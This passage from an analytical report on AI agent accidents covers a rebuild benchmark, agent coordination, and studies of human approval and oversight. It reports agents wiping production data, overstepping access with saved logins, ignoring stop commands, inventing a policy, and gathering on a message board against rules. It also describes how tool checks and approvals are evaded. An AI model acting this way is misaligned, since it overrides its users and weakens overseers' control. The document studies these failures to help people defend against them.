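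Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

where Pr[harm | …] is the probability of harm under the condition after the bar. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of finding it already there. Suppose a survey found more deletions at firms whose tests share a live database. Those firms might also give their agents vaguer instructions and broader logins, and the survey could not separate these influences. An experimenter who changes only the database can.

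The role of the tests is partly reconstructed, because the public accounts describe a shared database and a destructive command but give few details of the steps that connected them. In the rebuild, preview, test and production share one database, as documented in a file in the repository. The test setup recreates a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The bug, the freeze and the reason for running the tests are the same in both versions.

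Across five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. But one of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, left the records intact in all 66 of its runs. The shared database therefore had no measurable effect on that model but a large effect on some of the others, so the formula applies to one model at a time.

### Five conditions for a fair test

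A rebuild has to meet five conditions before the difference between the two copies is evidence about the reported cause.

| Condition | Requirement | Check in the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of doing the task leads to the harm | A deliberately reckless script wipes the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | Nothing an agent does in the control causes the harm | The reckless script leaves the control's records intact |
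| Minimal difference | The copies differ only in the hazard | Software compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work leads to the hazard, without more pressure than the report describes | A model from another vendor walks through the task and judges whether running the tests is a normal step |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A "claim card" links each element to a sentence in the report |

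If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm is a sound estimate for the rebuild. The last two determine whether that estimate also applies to the original accident. For example, if a builder added a threat that the customer would leave unless the agent finished in ten minutes, the comparison would still be valid, but it would be about an agent under time pressure that the accident report did not mention.

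*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) also compares each hazardous test with a hazard-free twin, but it requires each test to be fair, meaning that the agent already has the information it needs to decline. ROGUE-AI does not require this, which suits a study of accidents because real agents often lack the information that would have warned them.

The second condition excludes accidents in which two hazards were each sufficient. Suppose a clean-up script would also have wiped the records if the tests had not. The records would then be lost even if the tests had been given a temporary database, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the shared database was harmless. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, handles this by changing both causes together and assigning half of the responsibility to each. In ROGUE-AI, a control that changed only the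 database would fail its check, so the builder would have to simplify the accident.

### From 253 reports to 108 rebuilds

AI agents do most of the work, in six steps:

1. **Search.** Six rounds of web searches produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.
2. **Verification.** Another agent compares each record with the most detailed source it can open. This left 244 incidents.
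3. **Selection.** An incident is eligible if an action the agent chose caused the harm and a rebuild would not require training a model. The 199 eligible incidents fall into 38 combinations of setting and root cause, according to labels by two models from different vendors. Wang and colleagues chose the best-documented incidents in each combination and later added others, which gave 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents.
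4. **Building.** A coding agent writes the task, the prompts, both copies of the environment and a "state check", which is a program that inspects the environment afterwards for harm. The builder hides the hazard in ordinary data, such as a configuration file. A tool named "delete_prod_db" would give the test away.
5. **Review.** A model from another vendor examines the build. Faults go back to the builder, up to three times, before any model under test runs.
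6. **Running.** Each of the five models attempts the task three times in each condition. The state check then looks at files, database rows, sent mail and payments. The agent's own account does not count.

A person steps in only if the agents cannot confirm a source, three labellers give three different answers, or a build still fails after its third repair. The whole process cost $3.28 per rebuild. Running a new model through the full set costs between $0.54 and $47, so a vendor could afford to do it before every release.

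### What a few runs can establish

GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%). The estimated effect of the hazards is therefore 17.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the harm. This slightly overstates their effect, because some controls lack both the hazard and the cue that makes the harmful action attractive.

The 17.9% is an average over very different accidents, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular firm's agent will have an accident. When Wang and colleagues repeated 15 of the rebuilds with this model, a clean-up script that reached the user's home directory caused harm in all 30 runs, while a rebuild of an excessive cryptocurrency payment caused none in 60 runs.

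Three runs with the hazard and three control runs are too few to judge one rebuild on one model. Even if all three hazard runs cause harm and no control run does, the result could be chance. There are 20 ways to pick three runs out of six, so if the hazard made no difference, the three harmful runs would all be hazard runs 1 time in 20. Wang and colleagues call a rebuild "supported" only if this probability is below 1 in 20 after correcting for testing many rebuilds, so they pool the runs of all five models.

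A result of zero needs similar care. If the true rate of harm were 20%, the chance of 15 harmless runs in a row would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, which is unlikely but possible. At a true rate of 10% it would be 21%, which is not even surprising. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates, gives an upper limit for *n* harmless runs of

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 15 runs the limit is 20%, and for 30 runs it is 11%. But the 15 runs normally consist of three from each model. For one model with three harmless runs, the same formula gives 56%, so the result barely restricts what that model might do.

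### How much of the harm came back

The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. One of the clearest results came from rebuilding a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, including one with Medicare statistics. The models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of 30 control runs.

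Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. That figure includes several kinds of success.

| Result | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five models caused the harm in the main runs | 57 |
| Only an older or weaker model did, with the rebuild unchanged | 23 |
| A model did after changes to the rebuild | 16 |
| No model did | 12 |

A rebuild counts as reproduced if even one run is harmful. Of the 57 rebuilds in the first row, 32 (30% of all rebuilds) passed the statistical test. The changes behind the third row only removed something the report did not mention, gave the agent more turns, or restored a product detail, and the controls received the same changes. Still, adjusting a rebuild until a model fails will produce more failures than trying once. The 89% therefore shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible for *some* model,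 and the 18% to 33% is more relevant to a firm using one of the five models.

In 23 rebuilds, only older or weaker models repeated the accident, which suggests that some dangers are going away. For example, a cryptocurrency transfer worth about $441,000 recurred only with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers tested later, caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same rebuilds.

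Seven of the 12 failures were destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro outage and the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. The published reports leave out what led to the harmful command, so the builder had to guess. Wang and colleagues note that a failed rebuild does not show that a report is false. The dispute over Kiro remains open.

### Ordinary hazards and deliberate attacks

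Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused harm in the field. Of those, 62 involved no attacker, and only two of the 72 were prompt injections. Among the 89 demonstrations by researchers, 88 involved an attacker. As with other collections, these counts cover only what people published. The most common causes of harm in the field were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking a drastic step without the confirmation or limit a person would have needed (21). In another incident, a personal assistant shortened its stored conversation to save space, lost the instruction to only *suggest* deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails.

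All five models caused harm more often in rebuilds without an attacker than in those with untrusted instructions, the category that covers prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of runs without an attacker. But malicious or altered tools and packages led to harm in 49% to 73% of runs, the highest range of any root cause. Across all types of attack combined, three of the five models did slightly worse with an attacker than without one.

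Harm depended much more on the situation than on the choice of model. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. A firm that replaces its model but leaves the production credentials where they were may therefore do little to reduce harm.

### Which changes reduced the harm

To learn why the agents went wrong, Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time. They used only rebuilds in which the model had caused harm in at least two of its three main runs, so the starting rates of harm are high.

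| Change | Runs with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit experiment, the effective note warned that the tests drop the production database. The irrelevant note was the same length, so the improvement did not come merely from interrupting the agent with extra text. Repeating a rule had only a weak effect, which fits the original accident, in which the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing.

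Whoever writes such a warning must already know about the hazard, and a firm that knows its tests erase live data should fix the tests. Warnings are more useful for hazards the firm has to keep, such as a delete command that staff occasionally need.

The researchers also examined 208 harmful runs individually. In each, they went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times, first with nothing changed and then with a single edit to what it had read. In the replay experiment described in the previous section, Canale and Soulis replaced the agent's action with a better one. Here the model makes the choice itself, so the experiment tests what influenced that choice.

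At least one edit removed most of the harm in 118 runs, and several different edits did so in 62 of those, which is further evidence against looking for a single root cause. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 runs) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In another 42 runs, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model went ahead even when the hazard was stated in the last tool output. Giving the model more information will not prevent those accidents, so the firm needs a barrier outside the model.

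The experiments included four kinds of defence. The totals below combine the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after an adjustment to get round the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
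| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Checks on tools worked well until someone changed the form of the action. In one rebuild, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, and an outsider got round it by asking for them as an attached file. A check tied to content is harder to evade. When a tool changed after the user had approved it, harm followed in 15 of 16 runs where the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 where it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description.

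The perfect score for confirmation is a best case, because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired, unlike a finance manager with forty payments to check. Confirmation can also make agents less likely to complete their tasks. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without. Neither result is firm, because the tasks run with confirmation were different from those run without it.

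### Seventy agents and a message board

In the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated, the agents organised on a message board. It was unclear whether they did so because their tasks were impossible or only because their runs were longer. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step, in which agents begin to coordinate, but not the escape, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

One experiment ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note in their workspace, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in a configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first of them 62 seconds after the start. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still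 running.

Being unable to finish also mattered. Across the experiments, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent ever passed a key to another. The key holders may have finished sooner and had less time to look, but the first request came so early that an agent clearly didn't need a long run to make one.

In another version, a rule forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The rule failed, but there is no evidence that it backfired, because that version also contained a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack. The agents could also read one another's posts, so a run with 70 agents provides less evidence than 70 independent tests would.

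In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, who works for the security vendor Check Point, tested one real agent alongside ten scripted teammates. The agent had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate had reversed its position, and in 98% when eight had. Direct urging instead lowered violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates as a reason, so an investigator who relied on its explanations would have missed their influence.

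### How far to trust a rebuild

As a check on the builders, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 runs of the new versions and 11 of 33 runs of the old. But the new and old versions matched on whether the accident recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Chance alone would produce five or six matches if each set reproduced about half of the accidents.

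This is a serious weakness for an accident investigator, who needs a verdict on one accident rather than an average over a hundred. A firm could commission two independent rebuilds and treat any disagreement between them as a sign that the report leaves out something important.

In a test with 26 builds, the reviews rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. Another AI agent had decided which builds were faulty, so this test also depends on a model's judgement. Some faults still reached the final set. In seven rebuilds, every control differed from the incident copy in more than just the hazard, and five of those seven count as supported.

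Models from the same vendors built, reviewed and attempted the tasks. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, a builder and a reviewer may both see a step as natural when a human engineer would find it odd. Using ordinary code to determine whether harm occurred is a good safeguard, but it does not make the situation realistic.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their simple scaffold distorted the results by running ten of the rebuilds in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, close to the results with the same models in the researchers' own scaffold. All the harm came from one rebuild, in which the files on a computer were empty placeholders for documents stored online. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

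The rebuilds leave out the organisation where the accident happened. Each begins after somebody has connected the tests to the live database, so it can show that the connection matters but not why it existed or who knew about it. The labelling rules widen this gap. If a report names several causes, the label goes to the one closest to the agent's decision, which will rarely be a deadline or a missing review.

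### Replaying the original run

Some researchers replay accidents without letting a model decide anything. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays the model's recorded outputs and runs only the repaired part of the software. In one of its six small examples, an agent mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock instead of $1,000. The test confirms that a new limit blocks that sale. Squidbrake, described by Wang and colleagues, similarly reruns the commands from 12 incidents against its own rules. These tests are a quick way to check a repair, but they cannot show whether an agent would make the same choice again or whether the hazard blamed for the accident influenced that choice.

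A company that holds the complete record of a run can test an explanation for an accident more directly. Anthropic did so after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. Its investigators later edited the record to make the surroundings look more real and reran the model from just before it decided to upload the package. In 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated belief.

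The investigators also inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Wang and colleagues put their warnings after every tool output, which may partly explain why the warnings worked.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the accident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated some part of the setting as fake. A rebuild therefore cannot fully show what a model would do if it believed the setting was real. ROGUE-AI has the same limitation because its companies, mailboxes and wallets are all synthetic. Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the accidents from the news. Three models identified the right accident from the opening in only 12 of 108 rebuilds,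 but a model can suspect it is being tested without recognising the accident.

An environment restored from saved files may not behave as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when they were common. The saved files had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and storing that position removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run before changing anything in it. The comparison should cover individual steps, because the final results matched even when the steps did not.

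## Evidence on human oversight of agents at work

User confirmation prevented all the harm in the rebuilt accidents, but the user was simulated. The worry that people make poor supervisors of reliable machines goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers added that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, and described automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent information.

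At the wholesaler, the finance manager who has approved a year of correct batches has little reason to expect a mistake in today's. If the agent has also taken over entering invoices, the manager may no longer remember which suppliers have similar names.

### What people could know, see, stop and undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what people could understand, observe, control or repair when an agent failed. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched by product name, tag and title and, after removing duplicates, had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual harm or no failure in the interaction with people, which left 695 cases. Their definition of an agent includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and a car's autopilot, so many of the cases involve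 systems unlike an office agent.

The researchers also checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate the searches missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 on the failure modes and 0.95 on the level of autonomy. The same two people had developed the definitions through more than sixteen rounds of revision, so other people using the codebook might agree less.

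Autonomy here means how much an agent does between points of human involvement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's capabilities. Incident reports rarely give enough detail to distinguish five levels, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues used two. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent makes and carries out decisions while the person delegates, approves or observes. The case in which the finance manager approves a batch would therefore count as high autonomy.

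| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
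| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Delegated authority spreads | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

One incident can have several failure modes. Like the registry figures on autonomy, these counts do not measure how often a failure happens in use. All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers built the list from a collection with almost twice as many low-autonomy cases as others. The more useful finding is that the same mode takes a different form when the agent does more by itself.

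How much a person can *know* depends first on whether they recognise who is acting. Chatbots with low autonomy on a Meta service claimed to users to be licensed therapists. Cursor's support agent, which had high autonomy, answered customers as "Sam" and explained a login bug by citing a company policy that did not exist. Because the reply came through the official support channel, customers took it as the company's position, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

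A person may be unable to *see* one of an agent's actions or a whole job. An Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. In a case where the agent had high autonomy, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop but could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

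A person watching an agent may still be unable to stop it. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent mass-delete her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept deleting them until she reached her computer and ended the program.

*Undoing* a failure at low autonomy usually means correcting a statement. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction lasted only three days. At high autonomy, the agent may destroy what is needed to repair the damage. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member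 from a waiting list and could not restore the place. The member had never used the agent and had no chance to know, see or stop what it was doing.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that adding an approval step does not guarantee control. The agent may skip the step, or the product may lack one for the operation that matters. The agent may also inherit the approval rights of the person it works for, or the approver may accept everything out of habit.

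### How often people approve and interrupt

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If five requests in every thousand are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects exactly those five will approve 99.5%. The steps users take to avoid the requests are more telling. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study of 16 agent users, found that three read permission requests carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to stop the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),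 a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic analysis of the same product, in which new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

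Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The interruption rate also does not show whether users stepped in soon enough. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). That helps with a coding mistake, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

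People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks involved some human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones. Agents partly make up for this by asking questions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, but the agent checks in about twice as often. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it lacks something, but not when it acts on a wrong guess, as the PocketOS agent apparently did.

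Organisations that build their own agents have been more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports practitioners' survey answers about 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with an answer about steps, 68% ran for at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate output, used for 74% of the 31 systems with an answer about evaluation. In 20 further case studies, some teams kept agents in read-only mode or had an engineer carry out the agent's recommendations.

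The percentages are out of date because the survey ended in October 2025, and they may never have been typical because it drew largely on the researchers' professional networks. They do show that an organisation can choose to involve people often and still find the agent worth running, but they don't measure how well those people checked its work.

### Reviewers put to the test

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on whether people reject dangerous commands when an agent asks permission to run them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

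Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, but they were at work and knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The fall over a session is consistent with fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

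The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of the check's. Adding human approval as a second barrier would therefore have helped a company even less than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests, because they were especially likely to miss the commands that the automatic check missed.

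Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people review finished code. They had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects (28%) in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

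Most of the participants who failed had done some checking. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, but produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. They misread that evidence in five of those 35 attempts.

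In 34 of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating (79%), the participant rated their confidence four or five out of five. An approver who honestly tells an investigator that they were sure may therefore still have checked poorly. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six and seven people in those groups, respectively. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

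A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, one well-publicised accident probably won't keep a company's reviewers alert for long.

Evidence that supervision helps comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other half. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper counts the ties as improvements.)

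The agent may account for much of this success. Tested alone, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and paused to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided the 11 in at least 91% of cases. They avoided the other five in only 25% to 82% of cases, but still did better than people working alone on four of them. With the ticked box, for example, supervisors avoided the manipulation in 80% of cases, compared with 33% for people working alone. A pause at the right moment can therefore help, but it did little when information was well hidden on the page. Supervisors also noticed fewer manipulations overall, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose.

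All three experiments used artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most research on the subject. A finance manager who knows the suppliers might do better than a hired tester, or worse if they have a deadline and other work waiting.

### Minutes per change

Some reviews fail before anyone looks at the screen, because there is too little time. Suppose a software company has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking an agent's changes. Together they have 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. At 400 changes a day, each change gets

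1,800 / 400 = 4.5 minutes

The agent then improves and produces 1,200 changes a day. The same reviewers still have 1,800 minutes a day, so each change gets 1,800 / 1,200 = 1.5 minutes, a third of what it got before. Safeguards can drift in this way even when the rule that a person must approve every change stays the same.

As a rough comparison, participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the code, and both figures include time spent working with the agent. But each task was only a single function with a written list of requirements. If a careful review takes 10.8 minutes, the five reviewers can do about 167 a day, which is 42% of 400 changes or 14% of 1,200.

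The company then has to decide which changes deserve a review. If 20 of the 1,200 could destroy data or move money, reviewing each for 20 minutes would use 400 of the 1,800 minutes. Automatic tests, delays and backups would have to protect against mistakes in most of the rest. Spreading the review time evenly would give a change to a button's text the same 90 seconds as a change to the backup system.

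### A barrier or a formality

The case for approval is strongest for this small group of rare, irreversible actions. An agent can complete a deletion in seconds, and it may be impossible to undo. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left. A person who knew that customer data should stay inside the firm could have refused the request.

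The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people use their judgement when the question is worth answering. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure does not show that they catch dangerous plans. Anthropic's experiment also does not show how people treat a request that comes once a month, because its testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

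Asking less often would not be enough, since even early in a session the testers missed more than four dangerous commands in five. Approvers also need to see what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had told them too little. (Some reports involved both.)

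A company can test whether a better screen helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides a useful design in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed them by time and the other linked them to the consequences of the action, so any difference between those two groups should come from the arrangement. The wholesaler could run the same test with old payment batches and a few planted errors.

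If nobody makes such improvements, approval may do more to settle who takes the blame for an accident than to prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its maker.

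The low detection rates support the first half of this idea, that the person who gives final approval often has little real control. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, and had accepted it after running the tests. Outside the laboratory, that person would be responsible for code they could not fully judge. The experiments did not measure whether others then blame the approver. Evidence for that has to come from real accidents, such as the Kiro case, which Amazon attributed to "user error". In that case, someone had in fact decided to grant the wide permissions. An analyst therefore has to establish how much control the person had in each case.

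### Questions to ask about an overseer

An analyst can ask the same five questions about a finance manager, a code reviewer or someone on call for security alerts.

1. **What information did they have?** The analyst should look at the actual screen, in the order the person saw it. Did it show the effect of the action, and whether anyone could reverse it? The agent's own explanation matters too, because it can anchor a reviewer who reads it first.
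2. **How much time did they have?** This means the number of requests that day and the minutes available for each, along with the same figures from six months earlier. Forty payments in twenty minutes leave thirty seconds each.
3. **Did they have the authority to refuse?** A reviewer may have a "reject" button but need a manager's agreement to use it, or face complaints whenever a delivery is late. It helps to find out when somebody last refused and what happened to them.
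4. **What alternatives did they have?** If the finance manager could only accept or reject the whole batch, questioning one payment meant delaying thirty-nine others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found few controls between letting an agent carry on and switching it off.
5. **Would a stop have worked?** The command might have arrived too late or had no effect, as with the deleted emails. The agent might also have tried another route. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusal.

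The approver's memory is a poor source for several of these answers, especially after a loss. The analyst can get better answers by examining the approvals that person gave in an ordinary week and by timing a practice run of stopping the agent on a copy of the system.
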